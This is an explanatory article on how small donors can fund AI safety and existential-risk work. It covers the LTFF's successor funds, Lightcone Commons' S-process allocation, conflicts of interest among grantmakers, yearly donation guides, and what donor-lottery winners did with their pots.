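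Most of the money is for reducing catastrophic risks from AI through technical research, governance, forecasting and training. A small minority of grants may go to questions such as whether AI systems can be sentient. The fund doesn't support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless AI is involved, whereas the LTFF had kept the option of making grants in those areas.

Applications are always open. The team argues that many funders start with an idea of what should exist and then look for someone to build it. The team expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to request.

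The LTFF's $0.9 million, which EA Funds rounds up to $1 million, would pay for about 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. The team hopes to raise several times as much. It probably has to, because two grantmakers would soon run out of money to give away, and full-time salaries are due whether or not donations arrive. Part-time judges are easier to afford in a year with few donations.

The team has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause and size, assess their impact, and explain a representative selection. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. The reports would restore some of what donors lost when the LTFF stopped writing long ones. EA Funds said the first would come out before the end of 2026 and include measures of its progress, and it asked people to judge the fund by its reports. It also warned that replies to applicants would be slower in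 the first few months, and chose not to promise a response time until it could meet it. No report seems to have appeared by early December, so there are no public figures yet on whether full-time staff answer applicants faster than the LTFF did.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the money

Lightcone Commons opened in the summer of 2026. It belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka leads and which runs the discussion site LessWrong. The platform uses the S-process (the S stands for simulation), software built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The software has helped to distribute more than $100 million through that fund and an earlier programme called Lightspeed Grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that funders and recommenders can simulate many ways of delegating the money and see which grants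 would result.

In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), applicants begin by filling in a form about what they are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved and some logistical details. They can edit their answers later. Evaluators may also recommend people who never applied, which the LTFF's managers had wanted to do more often.

Each evaluator then ranks projects as if she were the only funder. She ranks each successive amount a project could receive separately, because a project's first dollars usually do more good than its last. Suppose she thinks the first $100,000 for project Alpha would do 10 units of good per dollar and the next $100,000 would do 6, while the figures for project Beta are 8 and 4. If she has $200,000 to direct, each project gets $100,000. If she has $300,000, the extra $100,000 goes to Alpha. She doesn't need to know her budget in advance, since the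 same ranking works for any amount.

Funders rank evaluators in the same way. A funder might let the evaluator she trusts most allocate her first $1 million, then split the next $1 million between that evaluator and a second one. She can also rank projects directly or bring her own evaluator.

When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose one funder is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000. The first pays $200,000 and the second pays $100,000. If the first thinks the project should get only $240,000, they split that amount, paying $160,000 and $80,000. The second can then add the remaining $60,000, bringing its own contribution to $140,000.

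A fixed rule is useful because charitable funders otherwise have a reason to wait. As the Lightcone Commons website points out, a funder who lets others pay first has more left for the projects that only she cares about. The rule doesn't remove that temptation. In the example, the smaller funder could save $100,000 by leaving the project off her list and letting the larger one pay the full $300,000. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can see each evaluator's ranking, and other participants may stop trusting someone who keeps ignoring good projects that are likely to get money anyway.

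Nobody can veto a grant, so a project that one strong opponent could have blocked at the LTFF can still get money here from the evaluators who like it. The opponent can only argue against it. Habryka wants people with very different views to be able to share costs without agreeing on everything. The design suits odd projects that a committee would reject, but it also makes it more likely that one mistaken enthusiast will fund something harmful. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment, but a funder can avoid this by paying directly.

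At the end of a round, everyone sees the proposed grants, can change their own budget or ranking, and can respond to the others' changes. Once all the funders approve, they have two months to pay. Habryka says he will bar anyone who misses the deadline from all future rounds.

The platform charges 3% on top of each grant and evaluators receive 2%, so the two funders in the example would pay an extra $15,000 between them. An evaluator whose rankings direct $1 million earns $20,000. Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 60 to 80 hours on a first round, including time to learn about the applicants, which would make the pay roughly $290 an hour. The percentage gives people with other careers a reason to take part, but it rewards an evaluator for persuading funders to follow her, whether or not her grants succeed.

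Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Habryka promised recommendations by about 23 October. One reader complained that with a round every three months and two months of evaluation, people could wait five months. Habryka replied that only the first round needed such an early deadline and that later waits would average about two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thought would cut the usual wait to two or three weeks.

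Some applicants can get money sooner from a direct grantor, someone with a budget from a funder who can act within days instead of waiting for the round. If the grantor pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round awards nothing, the grantor normally has $10,000 less to spend, so choosing projects that nobody else wants reduces their budget.

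Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of funders added up to about $24 million: $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from the LTFF and the ARM Fund, and $300,000 from two smaller donors. Tallinn's contribution depended on the others giving a total of $10 million. If Moskovitz had pulled out, the listed minimums from the remaining funders other than Tallinn would have totalled $9.3 million, and the round might have lost Tallinn's money too. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round.

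The Survival and Flourishing Fund still runs its own S-process and estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20 million to $40 million. Its applicants need a small advance award, called a speculation grant, to guarantee that evaluators will consider them. Lightcone Commons dropped that filter and planned no separate tracks for particular subjects, though funders may advertise for projects they want. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, people who apply through a fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought also enter the standard round.

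### Conflicts of interest among the successors

Habryka helped decide where the LTFF's remaining money went, runs the platform that was to receive most of it, and evaluates projects there. Parikh led the LTFF, is managing director of the ARM Fund, evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons, and advises the fund that received the seed grant. Both men have disclosed these positions. Lightcone also waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution, about $100,000 on $2 million, to avoid the impression that Habryka's organisation was profiting from a decision he had helped make.

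A reader of Parikh's announcement approved of the waiver but thought it did not address the more important problem of bias in where the money goes. In such a small field, many recipients are likely to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

Recognising favouritism is easier if funders have some way to respond to it. On Lightcone Commons, a funder who suspects that an evaluator is favouring friends can read the evaluations, see what others have said about them, and rank that evaluator lower. Habryka's announcement includes no rule requiring evaluators to withdraw from decisions about people close to them, so protection against favouritism depends mainly on the funders' scrutiny. That scrutiny was weakest for the LTFF's own contribution, which came partly from small donors. The LTFF's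 managers had the final say over that money, and two of them, Habryka and Parikh, were also evaluators, so they were helping to decide how much to trust their own evaluations.

Several other evaluators lead or work for organisations in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and Yafah Edelman is chief strategy officer at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Parikh prefers judges with such jobs, but an applicant may well be their colleague or competitor. Lightcone's staff give every application a rating of one to five stars before the evaluators read it, and one reader asked whether this would steer money towards the staff's own preferences. Evaluators can ignore the stars, but someone with 30 hours and hundreds of applications will probably start with the highest rated.

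Full-time grantmakers avoid some of these conflicts because they have no other employer that might apply for a grant. They can still have conflicts involving friends, former colleagues and, in Lundin's case, an organisation he helped to found. Their salaries also depend on the fund continuing, which gives them a reason to avoid strange grants that might put donors off. Part-time managers can make such grants more easily.

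The largest funders have interests of their own. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, says Tallinn is one of the biggest shareholders in the AI company Anthropic. If wealth from AI companies made a funder reluctant to restrain them, applicants who wanted to restrain them might struggle to get grants. Tallinn's published priorities are some evidence against this, because they include speed limits on training runs and a global off switch, neither of which would obviously help his shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of money tied to AI. Together they accounted for about $15 million of the $24 million on Habryka's list, so a crash in the value of AI companies could shrink later rounds badly.

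### What a small donor has to trust

A donor who gives $1,000 to the Transformative AI Fund is relying on Lundin and colleagues, who have no track record as a team, and on EA Funds to keep its promise of quarterly reports. Those reports would let her leave after a few months if she disliked the grants, without having to follow the field. She could also compare the reported waiting times with the LTFF's.

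The ARM Fund is the more natural choice for someone who trusted the old managers, since Parikh runs it and some of his former colleagues planned to keep making grants through it part-time. They have made grants for years, some with published explanations. But part of the ARM Fund's money goes through Lightcone Commons, so the donor also has to trust the fund's managers to choose well among evaluators whose notes she may never see. Evaluators can share their reasoning with every funder on the platform or with only a few people, and applicants' details are confidential.

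Some funds give small donors even less to check. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, and Longview offers its report on those grants to potential donors looking to give more than $100,000. Anyone giving less has to judge the fund mainly by Longview's reputation.

She can't join Lightcone Commons with $1,000 either. Habryka invites people who give away at least $100,000 a year and might well distribute $50,000 in the coming round. The winner of a $200,000 donor lottery would qualify. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who won the first lottery in 2017, was listed as a first-round funder for about $200,000. Habryka suggests that funders without an evaluator they already trust spend about ten hours choosing one, or 50 hours if they want to pick projects themselves. At the standard 5%, the winner would pay about $9,500 of a $200,000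 pot in fees. The winner could read nearly all the evaluations before committing any money.

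## The case for choosing openly with the help of yearly reviews

A donor who enters a lottery or gives to a fund usually leaves the choice of recipient to someone else. If she chooses for herself with the help of a yearly review, she can explain her choice to other people. Her explanation may change where they give, which a losing lottery entry is unlikely to do.

### What to tell a friend who asks

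Kaufman objects to donor lotteries mainly because they are hard to explain. In his 2022 essay, he imagines a friend who knows he cares about charity and asks where he donated this year. He replies that he traded $10,000 for a 1% chance of directing $1 million, and that he lost. The friend might listen to the whole explanation and want to learn more about effective altruism. But she might suspect a hidden flaw, or have no time for the details and conclude that he gambled away his donation. Kaufman expects the two bad reactions to be common enough to outweigh the good one and the benefit of the extra research.

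The friend, who wanted advice, also still doesn't know where to give. Even if the lottery makes sense to her, she probably won't enter one the first time she hears of the idea. If Kaufman had picked a charity, he could have told her how he chose it and answered her questions.

A commenter called Buck found it slightly hypocritical to promote effective altruism by giving less effectively in order to seem normal. Kaufman answered that he doesn't mind seeming odd, as long as people can see that he is doing good. Someone who lives with roommates to donate more is unusual, but her friends understand why, even if they would never do it. He wouldn't want anyone to give up on AI safety because another cause is easier to explain, but he thinks lotteries do too little extra good to be worth the confusion.

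Another commenter, Linch, pointed out that Kaufman is a prominent donor whose giving has been in the news, and that most people inspire less in donations than they give themselves. Kaufman replied that they only have to inspire more than they would have gained from a lottery. In the invented example of a $1,000 entry, that gain was about $21 if research could improve a gift by at most 5%, and about $443 if the limit was 50%. A donor who talks about her choices could plausibly persuade a colleague to give an extra $21 to something equally good, but $443 every year would be much harder for most people. Linch thought Kaufman's reply was a good argument and guessed that the two effects were of similar size.

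Christiano's suggestion of giving about 10% directly was partly an answer to Kaufman. In the comments on Kaufman's essay, Christiano says that a lottery entrant should have a best guess about where she would otherwise donate, and that a small gift there lets her talk about the decision from experience. He adds that anyone asked where to give can answer, whether or not she gave there herself. This answers most of the second half of Kaufman's objection but less of the first, because a friend who hears about the $100 may well ask what happened to the other $900.

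Reactions also depend on the audience. Christiano says many people in technology and finance like the idea of a donor lottery, and he suspects that he and Kaufman talk to different audiences. Buonanno, who won a lottery, confirms that most people react badly to the idea. He says they react even worse when he tells them he donates most of his income.

Christiano's other reply was that evaluators should answer to fewer donors who each have more time. If a thousand donors each spend an hour reading the same review, they can do little more than decide whether it sounds sensible. If a lottery leaves the decision to a hundred of them and each spends ten hours, they can follow up the sources and question the author. Christiano expects this would also make it easier to start a rival evaluator, which would only have to convince a few careful readers that its work was better.

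Public reviews get some of this scrutiny without a lottery. One reader in a thousand may work in the field and leave a comment that corrects a mistake for everyone else. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning each year, named Palisade Research among his five favourites in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024). A grant investigator at Open Philanthropy replied that it had recently recommended a grant to Palisade. A later reader could learn from this comment that a professional shared Dickens's opinion and that Palisade might need her money less.

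### How Larks compared organisations

Larks argued earlier that lottery winners needn't publish their research, but he published a great deal of his own. From 2016 to 2021 he wrote a yearly comparison of organisations working on AI safety. He compared his role to GiveWell's and to that of an analyst who studies companies for investors. He aimed to judge what each organisation had produced in the past year and set it against its budget.

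For the 2021 edition, Larks read research published between December 2020 and November 2021. He wrote a short paragraph on each paper, saying what it did and often whether he believed it. One paper introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Larks noted that the more advanced models gave more false answers, because they were imitating people. He mostly left out outreach, since he couldn't tell which organisation deserved credit for the growing interest in AI safety. He worked mainly from public information, but he also emailed organisations a few questions and showed drafts to more than twenty of them.

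In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about $1.9 million and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) about $117,000. Larks found GCRI remarkably productive for a group with a sixteenth of MIRI's budget. He also thought that hardly anyone else would do MIRI's kind of mathematical research. He made significant donations to both and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, which ran on about $60,000 a year. He had no formula for converting papers and dollars into a ranking, and admitted that the final weighing was subjective.

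A productive organisation may still have no urgent need for money. Larks therefore divided each organisation's cash and pledged grants by its planned spending for the next year. These are three of his results from 2021:

| Organisation | Planned spending in 2022 | Cash and pledges | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | $650,000 | $440,000 | 0.7 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2.0 million | $2.4 million | 1.2 |
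| 80,000 Hours | $3.6 million | $6.6 million | 1.8 |

Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of spending in the bank, because large reserves free them from having to persuade donors that their work is good. By that standard, AI Safety Support could use another $535,000 and the Berkeley initiative, which helps university research groups with tasks such as hiring, about $600,000. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours already had more than enough. Larks warned that these figures were only suggestive, because they depend on each organisation's own plans. AI Safety Support was planning to spend almost four times as much as it had in 2021.

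That year he also asked organisations which other organisation they most wanted to see funded, and the LTFF won by a wide margin. Some of the people he asked may have hoped for a grant from it, but he thought each could expect only a small share of any extra money.

Larks encoded his decision in a letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In 2021, after six years of comparing organisations, he gave to the LTFF and let its managers decide where the money should go. Many of the groups he thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate. He valued the fund's support for individual researchers and wanted it to have enough money for skilled people to make a career of its grants.

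He also told readers not to treat this as a recommendation. He had many conflicts of interest, some of which he couldn't disclose, so they should assume he might be biased about any organisation in the review.

The 2021 edition seems to have been the last. The field was growing while Larks had less time, and he was spending more of that time collecting information and less thinking. He hoped to hire a research assistant for the following year. A reader's essay, *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, had called it heroic to summarise a year of research and much harder to draw advice for donors from it. Larks did both alongside a job, and nobody seems to have done so on that scale since.

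### Guides from 2025 and 2026

More recent guides rely less on reading papers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) based *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* mainly on the applications he evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025. He describes each organisation's work, gives the organisation one of three confidence levels, and separately rates how much money it could use: less than about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, gets his highest confidence level but needed no money at the time. A companion website lets donors sort the list by mission, confidence and need.

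Mowshowitz warns that he had no time to investigate every promising application seriously. He leaves out organisations he considers a poor use of extra money without saying so, which makes it hard to tell whether a missing organisation was rejected, asked not to appear, or was unknown to him. He advises small donors to do only as much checking as the gift justifies, and considers organisations that regrant money a reasonable choice for people who don't want to do much research.

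In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) begins with his goals. He believes that AI acting against human interests is the biggest existential risk and that advocacy gets too little money compared with technical research. He wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, though he expects the campaign to fail and supports it only because the other plans seem worse. He then lists every relevant organisation he could find and discusses the leading candidates. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns.

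Dickens looked for a grantmaker he could defer to but found none he trusted enough, so he did the work himself, though he called himself "not qualified to evaluate AI policy orgs". His distrust comes from seeing groups that claimed to prioritise existential risk go on to do unrelated or harmful things. His posts are useful even to readers who don't share that distrust, because they show what changed his mind. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which tests how people respond to different messages about AI, was among his top five in 2024, and he gave it $10,000. A year later he doubted that such testing could use much more money well, and the fund dropped off his list of top candidates.

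A donor who already agrees with Dickens about a ban will get more from his post than from Mowshowitz's longer guide. The guide is more useful to a donor who is unsure, because it covers many kinds of work and Mowshowitz tells readers to ignore his views on which causes matter.

Other sources are less useful for comparing options. In the discussion *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, charities including MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, describe their own plans. A donor can learn from these pitches what her money would buy, but not whether something else would be better. Giving What We Can (2025) published its staff's personal choices on 30 December, which left little time for anyone who had to donate before the end of the year.

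Donors had less to choose from in 2026. Mowshowitz published no new edition of his guide, so a donor who used it that December was relying on investigations from 2024 and 2025.

### A fund's report on its own year

Funds also publish yearly reviews of themselves. Longview Philanthropy launched the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) in August 2022 for donors giving any amount who wanted to reduce extreme risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In November 2025, Longview's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) summarised the fund's annual report. That year 2,171 donors had given $1.5 million, an average of about $690 each.

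Longview Philanthropy says the report describes all six grants the fund made in 2025. Some supported policy work, such as training people for government jobs and bringing Americans and Chinese together to discuss AI and arms control. Others paid for research on what AI systems can do, including whether they could help someone misuse biology.

Longview Philanthropy's report from the previous year gave the amounts. The 2024 grants it listed came to about $1.29 million, including $733,000 for six European groups working on the EU's AI Act. A donor who thought European regulation would make little difference could see that more than half of the money had gone to that work, and stop giving. She could also read how Longview thought the 2023 grants had turned out.

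She could not check much of this herself. A description of six successful applicants doesn't show whether a rejected one was better, and the same people chose the grants and assess the results. It is also hard to tell whether the recipients would have found the money elsewhere. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, of which the public fund was about 3%. Longview's other donors shared the cost of some of the fund's earlier grants, and one of them might have paid for the same project if the fund had been empty.

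Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, assessed the fund for Giving What We Can using private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Giving What We Can then recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. A small donor who followed that recommendation relied on documents she couldn't read, though at least someone outside Longview had read them.

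The fund has since closed to new donations. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page explains that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. The fund granted more than $3.5 million in total, and Longview planned to publish a final report before the end of 2026. Longview suggests donors consider the Risks and Resilience Fund instead, though it hadn't evaluated that fund in depth.

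### Whether readers follow the advice

A review has to influence enough donations to justify the work. Suppose it takes 100 hours and the author values her time at $30 an hour. If the recipients she recommends do 10% more good per dollar than the ones her readers would have chosen, she has to redirect $30,000 to cover the $3,000 cost. That is far less than a lottery winner directs, but unlike the winner, she doesn't control the money and has to persuade donors to follow her recommendations.

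Weeatquince, the donor whose published research moved less money than hoped, still encourages others to try. But in the comments on Kaufman's essay, weeatquince advises them to have low expectations of changing anyone's donations, and doubts that the effective altruism community responds quickly to suggestions.

Larks had a larger audience. A reader of his first review, *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, said it addressed exactly the problem he had been debating and was enormously helpful. A year later, a commenter reported that the 2016 review was tied for the most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history. The same commenter strongly agreed with the 2017 edition and had just donated to MIRI, one of Larks's choices, but based that decision on having worked there. A popular review may therefore get credit for gifts its readers would have made anyway.

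Tremlett's *Where did you donate this year?* (December 2025) invited forum members to list their donations, and about fifty did. Eleven named GiveWell, its funds or its recommended charities, so published evaluation does influence donations in global health. Nobody credited a review of AI safety organisations, and nobody listed PauseAI US. Three people had given to Lightcone Infrastructure, Mowshowitz's first choice. The only one who gave a reason thought it was the most underfunded organisation, partly because Coefficient Giving had stopped supporting that kind of work.

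This is weak evidence, because most people listed only names and amounts, and some may have read a guide without mentioning it. But it suggests that few donors explain themselves the way Kaufman recommends, even on a site whose readers would be interested. GiveWell also has advantages that a lone reviewer of AI safety groups lacks, including paid staff, a long public record and charities with measurable results.

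### Where reviews mislead

Reviews go out of date quickly. In December 2021, Larks expected the new foundation funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to make large and thoughtful grants. FTX collapsed eleven months later. In its November 2025 appeal, Longview promised to spend new donations on organisations it would investigate in 2026, and by the following autumn the fund was no longer accepting money. Mowshowitz warns that his figures on funding needs may be out of date by the time anyone reads them, and he has somewhat less confidence in organisations he last investigated in 2024. A reader could learn of some of these changes by emailing the charity, but if a thousand readers did so, the charity would lose much of the time the review was supposed to save.

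Yearly reviews also favour organisations whose work outsiders can see. In 2017, MIRI told Larks that some of its main achievements were posts on its own research forum. Larks gave the posts little credit until MIRI turned them into papers, though he acknowledged that MIRI would look much more productive to anyone who counted them. His method also put new organisations at a disadvantage, since they had no past output to judge. He thought this was right for donors without inside knowledge, and that new groups should get their first money from people who know them well, as startups do, and turn to the public once they have a record.

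Mowshowitz also argues that if a project is obviously excellent and well known, somebody has probably funded it already, so the well-known projects that still need money include many that other funders considered and declined. He therefore thinks people do best when they give where they have local knowledge. A donor's money goes further when she knows of a good project that funders have never heard of, but she can't find such a project in a review that thousands of people have read.

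Each guide also depends heavily on one person's opinions and connections. Mowshowitz lists his own policy organisation first and his own newsletter second. He discloses that he has long-standing relationships with everyone involved in Lightcone Infrastructure, his top choice, and that he sits on the board of an organisation that used to house it. Readers can discount his enthusiasm accordingly, but they still can't know how a stranger would have ranked Lightcone.

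Reviewers differ in their views on strategy as well as in their friendships. Larks thought AI would become safer mainly through good technical research that won over other AI researchers. He believed that campaigning to the general public was probably harmful, because it could turn those researchers against safety rules. Four years later, Dickens chose an organisation that holds public protests. AI had changed a great deal in between, but better figures on budgets and reserves would not have settled the disagreement. A donor who reads both still has to decide whether public pressure helps. She may not have to decide this again every year, though. Dickens's priorities hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so he could refer readers to his earlier reasoning and spend most of his time on the organisations.

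## What lottery winners did with the money

A donor lottery chooses its decision-maker by chance. The 31 January 2019 draw had a $500,000 pot, and Giving What We Can's list of entrants includes one person who paid $62.50 for a 0.013% chance and another who paid $14,000 for a 2.8% chance. Neither had to show that they could judge grant applications.

AnonymousEAForumAccount considers it a basic flaw that a lottery gives the job of evaluating grants to whoever wins, while EA Funds selects its managers for their ability. The critic adds that winners rarely publish their work or become professional grantmakers, so most of what they learn is lost. Fund managers tend to stay and improve with practice, while each new lottery winner has to start without that experience.

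Between 2017 and 2025, entrants won 13 pots worth about $4.8 million in total. Three winners published reports on their grants, and two others wrote about the decision they faced.

### Grants that a small donor would not have made

Timothy Telleen-Lawton put $5,050 into the first lottery for an 11% chance of winning, and won $45,650. He writes in *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020) that with his own $5,000 he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With nine times as much, he looked for projects that would behave noticeably differently because of his money.

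In 2017 Telleen-Lawton gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which volunteers ran in their spare time. It was the largest donation the group had received and paid for one full-time position. After talking to Jan Kulveit, one of the group's leaders, Telleen-Lawton concluded that without the gift the group would have taken at least eight more months to hire anyone. The group later raised money from larger funders and helped to organise a summer school and a research programme on AI safety. The project had a minimum size, since a gift of $5,000 could not have paid for the position. However, its connection to existential risk is indirect, and the eight-month estimate relies on Kulveit, whose group received the money.

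In the spring of 2020, he gave the remaining $23,500 and some of his own money to Epidemic Forecasting. This new project combined models of Covid-19's spread with the judgement of skilled forecasters to help governments that could not afford such advice. He thought it would probably achieve nothing but was an excellent gamble. The project was deciding how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and he expected the usual funders to take much longer to commit. By August, a news article had cited its research and drug companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials, but it was too early to tell whether the gamble had succeeded.

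It took him more than three years to give the money away. With more to give, he was no longer satisfied with well-known organisations that seemed to be getting enough from foundations. He also paid little attention to the money while he held it. It grew by almost $3,000, but he thinks it would have grown by at least $5,000 more in an ordinary stock index fund. That missed growth is about 11% of the pot, and more than a full week of research would have cost him at $100 an hour.

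Telleen-Lawton thinks his biggest mistake was not telling more people that he had money to give. Neither recipient knew about the money until he or a friend found them. He worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and several of the Czech group's leaders had recently trained there as instructors. He believes living and working in the San Francisco Bay Area's effective altruism community made him much more likely to hear about projects like these. A winner without those connections might have taken even longer to find them.

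Adam Gleave won the $100,000 pot drawn in January 2018. His *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) explains his decisions mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still needed money. One was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter ruins harvests. The ALLFED grant is the clearest documented gift by a lottery winner to existential risk reduction. A later winner, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, cites it as an example of how a donor with a medium-sized budget can examine a very young organisation closely and fund its early work.

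Nuño Sempere (2021), in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, tried to estimate how much it mattered that Gleave won instead of another entrant. He measured this in research papers, adjusted for quality, and his 80% confidence interval was −0.05 to 0.5 of a paper. The interval includes negative numbers because another entrant might have used the money better. Sempere could have ruled that out only if he were confident that Gleave was among the best 20% of entrants, which he thought likely but not certain. He warns that his figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

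In a comment on Kaufman's essay, Paul Christiano, who ran the first lottery with Carl Shulman, says that the winners he knows most about could not have made several of their grants with smaller amounts. He adds that most small donors choose much less well than Kaufman, so winning would be valuable even if the extra thought it prompted only led them to follow GiveWell's recommendations.

### A winner who turned away from existential risk

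Rheingans-Yoo, a trader in Hong Kong, won the $500,000 pot in January 2019. He expected to spend most of it on the far future and on building up effective altruism. In *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1*, Rheingans-Yoo (2020) says he asked people he trusted for ideas and read through recent LTFF grants. He found that several large donors already knew the far-future organisations better than he could without dedicated work, and he expected more money to come from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. He also lived far from the Bay Area and London, and found it hard to assess an organisation when so much depended on knowing its staff.

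Rheingans-Yoo considered giving the money to the LTFF but found its grants difficult to evaluate for much the same reasons. Inexperienced winners who don't know enough to judge organisations may not know enough to judge the fund managers who choose them either. He eventually gave $165,000 to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products, with $120,000 going to its European branch and $45,000 to its Asia-Pacific branch.

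His method partly answers the complaint about skill, because a winner only has to know more than the experts about one thing. Suppose a charity has ten features, each of which multiplies its effectiveness. Large funders have studied the first five and guessed the rest, and they have given the charity money until the next dollar would do no more good there than elsewhere. A winner examines only the tenth feature and finds it 10% better than the funders assumed. She can then conclude that the next dollar would do about 10% more good there than elsewhere, even if she knows nothing about the first five features.

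Rheingans-Yoo thought that animal welfare donors overestimated how much moral arguments would persuade the public. He concluded that they therefore underrated the Good Food Institute, whose strategy doesn't depend on such arguments because it aims for alternatives to animal products that are cheaper and taste as good. He accepts that this kind of reasoning works only while it directs a small share of the money, perhaps 20%. It also fails if the experts had already considered the point and rejected it for a good reason, which an outsider can easily miss.

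The pandemic began as he was finishing these grants. Rheingans-Yoo (2020), in *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2*, covers another $201,400, all of it for the response to Covid-19:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | $100,000 | Quick grants to scientists studying Covid-19 |
| COVID-END | $80,000 | Summaries of research for policymakers |
| Bottleneck Fund | $15,000 | Small sanitation projects in developing regions |
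| Ian David Moss | $6,400 | Research on where else to give |

He spent about an hour reviewing the projects Fast Grants had supported and less than two hours on the scientists who assessed its applications. He also relied on what he knew of Tyler Cowen, the economist who led Fast Grants, from following his work for years. Among other checks, he had long conversations with Moss about COVID-END and looked at some of its reviews. He is nearly certain that researching everything to a high standard would have delayed the grants by months and made them much less effective.

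That December, Rheingans-Yoo thought he should have given Fast Grants everything he had left. He had planned a second grant if he found nothing better, but he didn't finish looking in time. None of Moss's new suggestions seemed good enough to fund, though Rheingans-Yoo still thought the research had been worth paying for. He had not followed up on what COVID-END did with his money.

Nearly two years after the draw, the winner had granted $366,400 and still held $133,600. None of the granted money was for work aimed mainly at existential risk. Covid-19 was a catastrophe, but humanity was always going to recover from it. He made his European grant because he trusted a particular team's hiring plans, and he advises small donors who like the Good Food Institute to give to its general budget instead. But Fast Grants could probably have used a small gift just as well. In December 2020 he invited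 people to propose projects in public, and wished he had done so as soon as he won.

### Winners who doubted that they could beat a fund

Patrick Brinich-Langlois won $500,000 in the 2020–21 lottery and wanted to use it for the long-term future. In *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?* (2021), he lists his options and asks readers for advice. He didn't think he had the local knowledge or expertise to do better than existing grantmakers, and acquiring it would have taken a lot of work, so he was considering the LTFF, Longview Philanthropy and a fund for effective altruism organisations. He also thought about investing the money for a few years, or putting it into a planned fund that might invest for centuries.

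Brinich-Langlois had not given much thought to what he would do with the money if he won. He entered because a winner can still give the pot to the LTFF, so the lottery seemed at least as good as giving to the LTFF directly. When a reader suggested a $1 million lottery, Brinich-Langlois replied that if he had no interesting ideas for $500,000, he probably wouldn't have any for $1 million. The theory of donor lotteries assumes that a larger budget makes new projects possible, but this helps only winners who can think of such projects or find someone who can.

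His readers disagreed about whether handing the money to another grantmaker defeats the purpose of a lottery. One thought the winner was meant to do something else. A second valued having more people make grants and saw a fund as a fallback if careful research turned up nothing better. A third said choosing between funds from the start was a great use of a win, and would be unhappy if a donor with no special advantage felt obliged to make her own grants.

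Brinich-Langlois also considered paying someone to research the question, but the best people were busy, and finding and managing someone would be a lot of work. A reader objected that the LTFF already did this research for free. Brinich-Langlois had still not decided when he wrote in July, about six months after the draw. The money wasn't invested for the first three months, mostly because he procrastinated. He estimates that if winners take a year on average to decide, keeping a pot like his in shares would add tens of thousands of dollars.

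Lorenzo Buonanno, who won another $500,000 lottery, was even less prepared. He says in the comments on Kaufman's essay that only after winning did he learn basic concepts such as population ethics, which asks how to value lives that don't exist yet. This supports the critic's view that a lottery can pick someone who knows far less than a professional grantmaker. Buonanno also warns that people might give a random winner's opinion more weight than it deserves.

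But the money also gave him a reason to learn. A year earlier, he had about $10,000 to donate and was reading criticism that made him doubt GiveWell's recommendations, but he couldn't justify the time to find out whether the critics were right. With $500,000, studying such questions made sense, and he expects what he learned to improve his later donations, career choices and advice to friends. His comment describes how winning changed his thinking, but it doesn't name the recipients, so it isn't evidence of how good his grants were. He wrote in 2022 that he would be better able to judge the experience in about five years.

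### Whether winners' knowledge is lost

In February 2025, AnonymousEAForumAccount wrote that the last published report came from the 2018–19 lottery. By that account, no later winner has reported how they spent their pot, including the entrant who won the $2 million pot in January 2022. The three reports cover pots worth $645,650, about 14% of everything entrants have won.

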